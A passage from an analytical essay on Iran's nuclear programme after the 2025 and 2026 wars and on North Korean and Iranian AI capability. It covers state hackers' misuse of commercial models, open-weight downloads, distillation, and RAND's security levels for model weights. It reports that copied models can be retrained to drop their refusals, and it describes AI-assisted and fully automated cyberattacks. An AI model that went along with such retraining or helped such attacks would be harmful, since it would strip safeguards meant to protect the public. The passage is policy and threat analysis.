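These estimates disagree less than they seem to, because rebuilding an industry of 22,000 centrifuges would take years, but enriching 60 percent uranium to weapons grade for one bomb needs very few machines. That enrichment takes about 56 separative work units (SWU). A single cascade of 164 of Iran's better centrifuges, at about 4 SWU each a year, could do it in about a month. That is less than 1 percent of the number of machines the strikes knocked out, so a small hidden plant could be enough despite the destruction at Natanz. Iran would still have to turn the enriched gas into metal and build a working weapon, which is probably why the intelligence estimate was months rather than weeks.

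### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This war did great damage to Iran's conventional forces, but much less to its nuclear programme. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, describes damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab. A structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor was also hit. Israel also bombed a uranium-processing facility, but American forces concentrated on Iran's leaders, missiles and arms industry.

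By May, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of nine months to a year, sources told Reuters. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thought the remaining material was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. American officials considered sending troops to seize it, but that would be very dangerous. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others argue that the war still reduced the threat because Iran can no longer defend its nuclear sites if it rushes to build a bomb, but that would help only if someone noticed the rush in time.

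American forces did not attack Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz, in either war, Cook (2026) reported in November in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* lists the complex as a place where Iran might rebuild its centrifuge programme. In late November Trump said that the United States would target it if it struck Iran again, but that Iran could still reach a deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*.

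The two sides agreed a truce in early April and signed a memorandum in June to end the war. Iran promised to leave its nuclear programme unchanged during the talks, but Dolzikova points out in *The Nuclear Question* that the text did not mention systematic inspections. The ceasefire broke down two weeks after it was announced, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The deadline for a nuclear agreement passed on 17 August, and the two countries have since exchanged strikes without returning to full-scale war.

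### What inspectors cannot check

When Israel first attacked in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. If enriched further, the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs, at about 44 kilograms each. The agency thinks about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. Inspectors have not seen any of the material since the attack, although the agency's own rules require a check every month.

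Satellite images show vehicles regularly going to and from the tunnel entrance. Iran could be moving uranium, repairing the site or protecting it against another attack, and inspectors would have to go in to find out which.

The new Isfahan enrichment plant is an even bigger gap in what is known. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is, whether it holds nuclear material or whether centrifuges ever ran there. The institute thinks Iran meant to put it inside the same mountain as the tunnels. If it survived, the uranium and the means to enrich it could be close together, but there is no public evidence that the plant works. In its November report the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

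Iran told the IAEA that month that it could not discuss renewed monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack, but repeated its commitment to resume safeguards when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The difficulty is real, since detailed reports on surviving equipment could also help an attacker choose targets. But 13 declared facilities escaped the 2025 strikes, and Iran gave inspectors access only to Bushehr in the months before the IAEA's June report.

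On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they argued no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. A week earlier, however, Trump had announced that the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to concentrate on crime and corruption at home, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

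Iranian officials gave mixed signals in December about talks with the United States. On the 5th Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said talks were possible if Washington was serious, and called the June memorandum a basis for them, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Two days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks with Washington. Access to the bombed sites was "not under consideration", according to Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief has also ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad.

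The attacks may have made Iran's leaders want a bomb more. Matthew Bunn of Harvard University told Jacobson that Iran is probably more motivated than ever to get one as a deterrent. Saddam Hussein greatly expanded Iraq's secret bomb effort after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981. But Iran did not seem eager to rebuild quickly between the two wars, according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's *U.S.'s and Israel's war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain*, perhaps because its leaders feared another attack.

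### Whether sanctions stop weapons programmes

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that sanctions work mainly by deterring governments that have not yet started a weapons programme. A government that depends on American trade, aid or protection doesn't start one because it expects to lose them. Those that start anyway mostly have little to lose, so sanctions are usually imposed on the governments they are least likely to stop, and they usually fail. Miller therefore thinks that cases like North Korea and Iran, which suggest that sanctions rarely stop a determined government, are misleading.

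Miller tested whether the threat of sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons by comparing the periods before and after a change in American law. In 1976 and 1977 Congress required the government to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology under certain conditions. Miller found that dependence on the United States predicted restraint much better after those laws than before them. New weapons programmes also became rarer, and came mostly from states outside American influence.

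Miller's argument is hard to test, because a programme that never started leaves little evidence of why. NPT membership also grew quickly in the same years, and American allies had other reasons not to build a bomb. But the argument fits the known cases well. American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on the United States for their defence. North Korea had almost no American trade to lose, and revolutionary Iran had already lost most of its trade with the United States.

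If he is right, the sanctions on North Korea and Iran may have been useful even though they failed to stop either one, because other governments could see what the programmes cost. But those governments could also see that North Korea kept its bomb and its government, so a regime that was already isolated may have concluded that a bomb was worth pursuing.

### Why North Korea got the bomb and Iran did not

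North Korea could punish an attacker severely long before it had a bomb. Central Seoul is within about 50 kilometres of the border, in range of hundreds of heavy guns and rocket launchers. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated in 2020 that one hour of fire could kill or injure well over 100,000 people there. When the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, its planners expected hundreds of thousands of military casualties in the first three months of a war. The threat of retaliation helps explain why nobody attacked, but not why North Korea thought it also needed nuclear weapons.

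Iran could also threaten its enemies with great harm. Its Lebanese ally Hezbollah had perhaps 150,000 rockets aimed at Israel until Israel destroyed much of that force in 2024, and Iran could block the oil trade through the Strait of Hormuz. The threat of a blockade did not stop the United States and Israel from attacking, and in 2026 Iran did block the strait, causing enormous economic damage. The ability to do great harm was therefore not enough to prevent an attack. North Korea's artillery near Seoul may have deterred one partly because no South Korean government wanted to take the risk that Israel took.

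Chinese protection also mattered, mainly because it kept North Korea's economy alive. China fears a collapse or a war on its border, so it has never completely cut off North Korea's oil supply. That didn't mean it wanted North Korea to have nuclear weapons, and it voted for every round of UN sanctions. China also bought most of Iran's oil, but this didn't enable Iran to finish a bomb.

The most direct explanation for why Iran has no bomb is that its leaders chose to stop just short of building one. As far as anyone has shown, they never ordered a bomb, even when they could have enriched enough uranium for one in under two weeks. They may have thought that being close to a bomb gave them much of the deterrence of having one without the penalties. This explanation does not account for why they kept to that choice after the 2015 deal collapsed, and being close to a bomb did not deter the attack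 on Iran in June 2025.

Their exposure to attack probably influenced that choice. Israel had already bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and its spies had penetrated Iran so thoroughly that a secret rush for a bomb would have been very risky. Yet Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until 2025, more than twenty years after the discovery of Natanz, so the strikes of 2025 and 2026 cannot explain why Iran had no bomb by then, although fear of attack might.

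North Korea also benefited from timing, because it had made plutonium before other governments acted together. Outsiders exposed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz years before Iran enriched uranium there. Iran's own restraint, probably strengthened by fear of attack, best explains why it has no known bomb. North Korea succeeded largely because it started early and its neighbours feared a war more than they feared its weapons. Neither outcome was inevitable, since Kim Jong Il could have kept the plutonium freeze in 2002 and Ali Khamenei could have ordered a bomb in 2023.

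## What dangerous AI capability means, and what the two states have now

A nuclear test shows the world that a state has a bomb. AI has no comparable threshold, because nearly every state already uses some of it, and some harmful uses need far more resources than others. It therefore helps to separate three levels of capability:

- **Level one:** using other people's models for hacking, fraud or surveillance.
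- **Level two:** running a model near the frontier without its maker's limits, for example for cyberattacks or weapons research. "Near" here means no more than about a year behind the best public models.
- **Level three:** training or improving frontier models at home.

### What each level needs

The figures below are rough estimates, and those for level three are a minimum.

| | Level one | Level two | Level three |
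|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | None, because the maker keeps them | A complete copy | The state trains its own or improves a copy |
| Chips | An ordinary computer | About eight data-centre chips for one copy | Tens of thousands, for months |
| Electricity | Negligible | About 10 kilowatts for one copy | 60 megawatts or more |
| Data | None | Little, unless the state retrains the model | Huge amounts of text and code, plus practice tasks |
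| Skilled people | Hackers or fraudsters | A few good engineers | Hundreds of researchers and engineers |

Level two requires enough chips to hold the model's weights in memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold the model. But one server can handle only a limited amount of work at once, so a state that wanted thousands of copies probing foreign networks day and night would need hundreds of chips or more.

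For North Korea, the chips and researchers needed for level three would be much harder to get than the electricity. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 50,000 chips would draw about 63 megawatts, not counting cooling. North Korea generates roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to South Korean statistics, or about 2,900 megawatts on average. The chips would use about 2 percent of that, which the government could probably spare.

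The harm at each level depends mainly on who controls the model. At level one, the model runs on the company's own computers, so the company can refuse requests, look for abuse and close accounts. Banned users often return under new names, but they never know which requests the company will notice.

At level two, nobody outside the state can block or monitor its use of the model, and engineers can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. This would matter most for hacking, which takes place entirely on computers. In weapons research, a model could check calculations and suggest why a test failed, but it could not cast explosives or balance a rotor, and both programmes lost years to such problems. A copied model also becomes outdated as other developers build better ones.

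A state at level three would no longer depend on what others release or fail to protect. It could develop abilities that foreign defenders had never seen, and it might lose control of a system it had built in secret and tested badly.

The levels rank independence rather than ability, so a hacker with a paid account may be using a better model than a state that runs its own. But AI companies tend to guard their best models most closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of misuse of the company's Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one case, which involved illicit distillation, targeted its strongest models. Either the extra safeguards worked or Anthropic missed some of the misuse.

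### North Korea's small research base

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s and in 1998 produced a program that plays the board game Go. It founded an AI research institute in 2013, and many of its universities have introduced AI courses since 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research*.

Few of the results are published abroad. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* counted 161 international papers from 2017 to 2023 that had a North Korean author and might involve AI, which ranked the country 145th out of 160. China published about 860,000 international papers that might involve AI in the same years.

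The count could be too high or too low. The search used about 800 terms, including general statistical methods, so some of the papers are barely about AI. It also left out North Korea's own journals, where sensitive work is more likely to appear. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors, although a UN resolution of November 2016 restricts scientific cooperation with North Korea.

The topics include textiles, robot motors, object tracking, satellite images and cryptocurrency. Much of this work needs only a desktop computer. In November 2025 the Institute for National Security Strategy, a research body linked to South Korea's intelligence service, reported that North Korean researchers had used an Nvidia card called the "GeForce RTX 2700". Nvidia has never sold a card with that name, so the institute or the researchers probably meant the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with 8 gigabytes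 of memory. Holding the trillion-weight model described above would take 63 of these cards, and they would run it very slowly. Published papers show only the equipment that researchers were willing to name, and a military laboratory may have better equipment.

The clearest military study appeared in a North Korean journal in 2022. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to make decisions in a simulated battle. The program earned rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for how long it survived. 38 North considers the simulation to be at an early stage. A researcher with the same name as the lead author has also published on transfer learning, which would suit a country with few chips because adapting a trained model to a new task takes much less data and compute than training a new one from scratch.

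The evidence for other uses is thinner:

- **Drones:** State media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. Outsiders cannot tell how much the drones do without a human operator.
- **Surveillance:** A North Korean company has advertised security cameras that use neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. The flyer does not show how many cameras are in use.
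- **Research Center 227:** Daily NK, a Seoul news site with unnamed sources inside North Korea, reported in March 2025 that the Reconnaissance General Bureau was opening a centre for AI-assisted hacking. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* repeats the claim only as something that "reporting suggests".

North Korea may also be learning from foreign AI companies. According to 38 North, some of its remote workers look for jobs in AI development, and one of them attracted interest from roughly 20 companies in one day. Workers in such jobs could learn the tacit knowledge that papers leave out. But the example comes from an unpublished analysis by one investigator, Michael Barnhart, and shows only that employers were interested, not what any worker learned or brought home.

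### Iran's larger base and its losses

Iran's leaders have themselves compared AI with nuclear technology. In August 2024 Ali Khamenei told the cabinet that Iran had to master the deeper layers of AI, or foreign powers would one day create an AI version of the IAEA and make Iran ask for permission to use the technology. Under a national plan adopted that year, Iran aims to become one of the ten leading AI countries within about a decade. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and meant to keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

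By most counts Iran is among the top twenty countries for AI papers, but many of its best researchers leave. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2019 and found that about 3 percent of the top group had earned their first degree in Iran. Iran was not among the main countries where the top group worked. A state that wants to train frontier models needs a few hundred people of this calibre, so the loss matters more than one would expect from the paper count.

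Iran is also short of hardware. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 at Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops (560 trillion calculations a second). Ten to twenty Nvidia H100 chips can match that speed on the same high-precision arithmetic. Shops in Tehran sell Nvidia gaming cards despite the American embargo, but there is no reliable public count of the data-centre chips in the country.

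Power shortages and internet shutdowns also make research harder in Iran. In recent summers its power stations have fallen short of peak demand by roughly 20 gigawatts, and the government has closed offices to save electricity. The government has also cut most people off from the global internet in crises, including the war of June 2025 and the mass protests of January 2026. During a shutdown, researchers cannot download code, data and open-weight models as they normally do, though officials and some favoured users stay connected.

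The power shortage alone would not rule out a large AI cluster. The 63 megawatts in the earlier example is about 0.3 percent of the summer shortfall, and Iran protected its centrifuges through worse economic trouble. The 2026 war has probably made all these problems worse, if only by giving the government many other things to rebuild and specialists another reason to leave.

Iran already uses AI to police its population. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University to find women not wearing the compulsory headscarf. Facial recognition is much older and cheaper than frontier models, but it can still do serious harm.

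### How state hackers use commercial models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their AI services in North Korea or Iran. People there get around this with foreign phone numbers, borrowed or stolen accounts, and software that hides their location. Most of what outsiders know about what these people do with AI comes from the companies' own reports on accounts they have closed.

North Koreans used AI early on to get jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described banned accounts that had been used to write material for fraudulent job applications. The company could not establish where the users were, but their behaviour matched the North Korean remote-worker scheme. According to 38 North, some of these workers now feed live subtitles from job interviews into a model and read out its answers, and more began using faked faces and voices from the third quarter of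 2025.

North Korea's hackers use AI for more technical work:

- **Research on targets:** A group that Google calls UNC2970 used its Gemini model to gather intelligence on targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google*.
- **Software flaws:** APT45, the group that American prosecutors link to the ransom attacks on hospitals, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test code that exploits them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, judged that this gave the hackers a collection of attack tools that would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

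The best-documented Iranian user is APT42, a hacking group that researchers connect to the Revolutionary Guards. In late 2025 it was using AI to look up official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. By September 2026 it was using AI to build infrastructure for attacks and to try to take apart software licensing systems, according to Ynetnews' *Google*. Google described the second task as an effort to get past companies' advanced defences.

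Iran also uses commercial AI for propaganda and spying. Iranian propagandists have asked models for detailed instructions on lighting, camera angles and skin texture to help image generators produce convincing photographs of people who do not exist. Iranian users also had Claude build a browser extension that collected people's identities from social networks, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient (TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*).

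The propaganda has had less success. Google Threat Intelligence Group found no "breakthrough capabilities" in the influence campaigns it studied, including Iranian ones. Anthropic found that most content from such campaigns drew little or no response from real people, though state broadcasters reached real audiences.

These reports are useful but incomplete, because each company sees mainly what happens on its own service, and only the abuse it detects. Anthropic notes that it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The companies also have an interest in appearing watchful, and perhaps in showing that their models are powerful enough to be worth stealing. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026), John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in September that we can assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" and have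 benefited from it, which is a sensible assumption rather than a measurement.

### Whether AI has added new abilities or only speed

For years the main finding in these reports was the same: AI made hackers faster but didn't let them do anything new. In October 2025 OpenAI still thought most hackers were adding AI to "old playbooks", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

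A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that hackers had begun to use malicious software that calls on an AI model during an attack and alters its own behaviour. Google has since reported two more firsts, the latest of which is covered in Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

| Reported | What was new | Who did it |
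|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that consults an AI model while it runs | Several groups, including Russian military hackers |
| May 2026 | Attack code, probably written with AI, for a flaw its victims did not know about | Criminals |
| November 2026 | An attack with no human involved at any stage | Russian-speaking hackers |

In the November 2026 case, a system of several AI agents compared versions of widely used software from before and after security fixes. It worked out each flaw from the changes, wrote code to exploit it and launched the attack. The hackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The system left obvious traces, and Google did not name a group or state behind the attack.

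Anthropic came closest to the old finding in September 2026. None of the hacking operations it described depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, but one person could now attack dozens of victims at once, and some break-ins took only two or three hours. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data.

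So the late 2026 reports still support the claim about speed and scale, but it is less reassuring than it was. A person who can do the work of a team has in practice gained an ability, even if every step is familiar. Otto reports that the number of flaws attackers exploited before the software's makers knew of them also rose, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 22 in August 2026. AI may explain part of that rise, though better detection could too.

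The effect on North Korea and Iran is harder to judge. North Korea already had hackers good enough to rob a central bank in 2016, so it probably gains less skill from AI than an amateur does. It is limited by how many trained people it has, and AI eases that limit. But AI also helps its criminal competitors and the defenders of the companies it attacks. Google has not attributed any of the three firsts to North Korea or Iran.

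### The level each state has reached

Both states have clearly reached level one. Several companies have independently caught hackers, job applicants or propagandists working for the two states using commercial models, and given the technical detail in cases such as APT45's, the companies are unlikely to be wrong about the general pattern. North Korea appears to use the models more to make money, and Iran more for surveillance and propaganda, although the companies' choice of cases may exaggerate that difference.

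There is no good public evidence that either state has reached level two, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. A company can close accounts on its own service, but it cannot see a copy of its model running on someone else's server, and a server is far easier to hide than a centrifuge hall. Hackers elsewhere already run smaller or open-weight models on machines they control. Both states have engineers who could do the same, so reaching level two depends mostly on whether they can get a good enough model and a few dozen suitable chips.

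Neither state is near level three. North Korea has published too little research to suggest that it has a large group of capable researchers, and there is no public evidence that either country has a large enough computing cluster. Iran has more trained people, but it would have to persuade many of them to stay or come home, and then obtain tens of thousands of chips for them to use.

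## Getting a finished AI model by copying or theft

A state that cannot train a strong AI model can still try to get someone else's. It can download a model with published weights, which takes a day or so. It can use a stronger model's answers to improve a weaker one, which takes chips and some skill. Or it can steal a developer's private weights, which is the hardest method but the only one that could get it the very best models.

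### Downloading an open-weight model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot take it back. A licence may forbid some uses, but a government that already ignores UN resolutions is unlikely to obey it. The user can also run the model without an internet connection. Even a very large model fits on a few portable disks, so a North Korean working in China could carry one home.

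North Korean hackers seem to have started running models this way. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, published an analysis of servers that it attributes to Kimsuky, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The company found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running AI models on one's own computer. The servers contained key files that Ollama creates when it is first started, so the group had at least started the program. Someone had also connected GPT4All to a collection of documents, which lets a model search them before it answers. Genians thinks the group could use this to pick out the valuable parts of stolen files.

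The servers also held speech-recognition software, components for building AI into other programs, and Korean-language tutorials saved from blogs. Genians found no large training datasets and no model files of the kind that training produces. It concluded that the group was learning to use existing models and had not trained any of its own. The group's members also used two commercial services, ChatGPT and an AI coding tool called Cursor.

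These findings all come from one company, which sells the kind of security software its analysis recommends. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* cautions that nobody could verify them independently. The attribution is plausible, because the typed questions contained North Korean spellings and the attacks resembled earlier ones by Kimsuky. It is much less clear how good the group's models were. The Next Web calls the three programs "open models", but they are software for running models, including ones small enough for an ordinary laptop, so finding them does not show that Kimsuky had a model near the frontier.

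### How far open models trail the frontier

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates come from Epoch AI, an American research group, and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI also published. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of tasks a model can finish. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

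| Source | What it measures | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, first half of 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

The gap between public and private tests suggests that the lower figures are too low. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their models' scores. Raschka also compares open models only with publicly available closed ones, and companies may have had stronger unreleased models for months.

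The lag also changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and a day further behind each day after that. But the lag at release has been fairly steady, at roughly two to six months for several leading open models since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the average gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

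Mozilla estimates that the best closed models can finish tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. That is a disadvantage for a company competing for customers, but it matters less to a state that is content with last year's ability, because every estimate of the lag in the table is under a year. Such a state can already download a model at least as good as the best one that customers could buy in December 2025.

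How useful a year-old ability is depends on what the state wants to do with it. An old model remains just as useful for warhead calculations after other countries get better ones. It may become less useful for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix flaws first, but many defenders are slow. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. The researchers gave the model the fixes to work from, so the test does not show that it could find unknown flaws as easily.

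Other governments can do little about downloads. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban could hardly have stopped Chinese companies from publishing their weights.

### Distilling a stronger model

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Suppose the developer has 100,000 mathematics problems with known solutions. It asks the strong model to solve them step by step, discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer and trains the weaker model on the rest, so that the weaker model learns the steps as well as the results.

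Distillation loses some of the original model's information. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, but a customer normally sees only the word it chose. For example, a model might give one diagnosis a probability of 70 percent and another 25 percent, but its answer would show only the first. Companies may also hide a model's detailed reasoning, partly to make distillation harder.

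Distillation works poorly for abilities that the collected answers do not cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes small models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to impress human judges, but they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training examples. Long tasks are probably hard to copy for a similar reason. A record of a successful task shows few of the mistakes that could have happened, so the weaker model gets little practice recovering from them.

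Distillation later worked better in fields where developers could check the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own R1 model, and the smaller models improved greatly at mathematics and programming. Distillation can therefore pass on considerable skill in such fields if the weaker model is already fairly capable.

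In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say they extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of words, in millions of exchanges with models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the advisory, the companies used intermediaries to get around restrictions on Chinese users, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

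Distillation is a standard technique. The agencies themselves call it "legitimate and useful", and American companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors.

The agencies also call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which is harder to judge. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of that, although good worked solutions late in training can matter far out of proportion to their number. Even with distillation, these companies were not small operations. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, but *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure excludes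 earlier research, and cites analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

North Korea could distil a model for a narrow purpose with far less, by starting from an open model and training it on a few thousand examples. It has little reason to attempt more, because several of the accused companies publish their weights. If the accusation is true, North Korea and Iran can download models with some of the abilities of American ones without opening an account.

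### RAND's security levels

Most frontier AI companies keep the weights of their best models private. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels for these weights, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, use the same classes of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
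|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers, in a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

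RAND defines the top level more cautiously than the others, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts and counted 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, but the list also includes bribing employees, placing an agent in a job, compromising a supplier and breaking into a building. Attackers have already used the great majority of the 38. A thief needs only a few attacks to work, and protection against one kind does little against another, so a company has to defend against all of them.

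The weights of a large model fill a terabyte or more, which makes them harder to steal. At level 4, RAND calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. At one megabit a second, copying a terabyte would take about three months, giving the company time to notice.

### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which should stop criminals and most insiders but not a determined state. Anthropic similarly says its security meets a standard that should stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

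The companies' plans for the higher levels are vague. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against states. Anthropic's safety policy promised to do so by the time AI could greatly speed up AI research, but according to the article, it was doubtful that the company was on course. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than level 4. Security teams have good reasons not to publish details, so outsiders could be underrating them and have no way to check.

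RAND does not assign North Korea to a class of attacker. North Korea could pay for many level 4 operations, since the Bybit theft alone brought in $1.5 billion before laundering costs, 150 times the $10 million that RAND budgets for one operation. RAND also repeats a 2015 allegation that North Korea was spending $400 million to $800 million on hacking, though that figure is old and hard to check. The supply of skilled people probably limits North Korea more than money does. Judging by their record, its best groups belong at level 4, at least for the targets they care about most.

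North Korea may well be able to steal a model's weights, but its thefts of cryptocurrency are not strong evidence that it can. The hackers who robbed Bybit needed a few approved transactions and did not have to stay hidden once the coins had moved. A thief copying weights has to move an enormous file unnoticed. The group that took data from an American defence contractor got a little over 30 gigabytes, about 3 percent of a terabyte.

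### North Korean interest in AI companies and their suppliers

North Korea's best-documented interest in AI companies is in getting jobs at them. Its remote workers have applied under false names, and RAND lists placing a candidate at a company among 38 kinds of attack. Most of these workers seem to want the salary. A new remote programmer would not normally have access to model weights, and at security level 3 RAND recommends that companies reduce the number of people who do. An employee could still learn how the company works and who has access to the weights.

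North Korean hackers also attack suppliers to reach their real targets, as they did when they robbed Bybit through the company that made its approval software. The Next Web describes North Korean groups planting malicious code in software packages to steal the login details of developers who use them. These attacks have mostly targeted people who handle cryptocurrency. But AI companies rely heavily on the same sort of free software, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even fairly weak attackers could exploit it.

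North Korea has also targeted the chip industry. In March 2024 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that North Korean hackers had broken into two makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and taken product designs and photographs of their sites. The agency suspected that North Korea wanted to make its own chips for satellites and missiles.

There is little public evidence that North Korean hackers have tried to steal model weights. They could have tried without anyone finding out, but a simpler explanation is that they have little reason to, because stolen cryptocurrency brings in money immediately and good open models are free.

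### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. In March 2023, the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had given only to approved researchers, appeared on the internet. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had also leaked. In both cases, someone with permitted access seems to have leaked the files, which anyone could then download.

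Other known breaches exposed technical information or access to a model, rather than its weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and saw details of its designs, and that in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. As described, that breach let the group use the model but did not give them a copy.

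The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a model's files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and a state that had stolen a model would gain by keeping quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What a thief could do with the file

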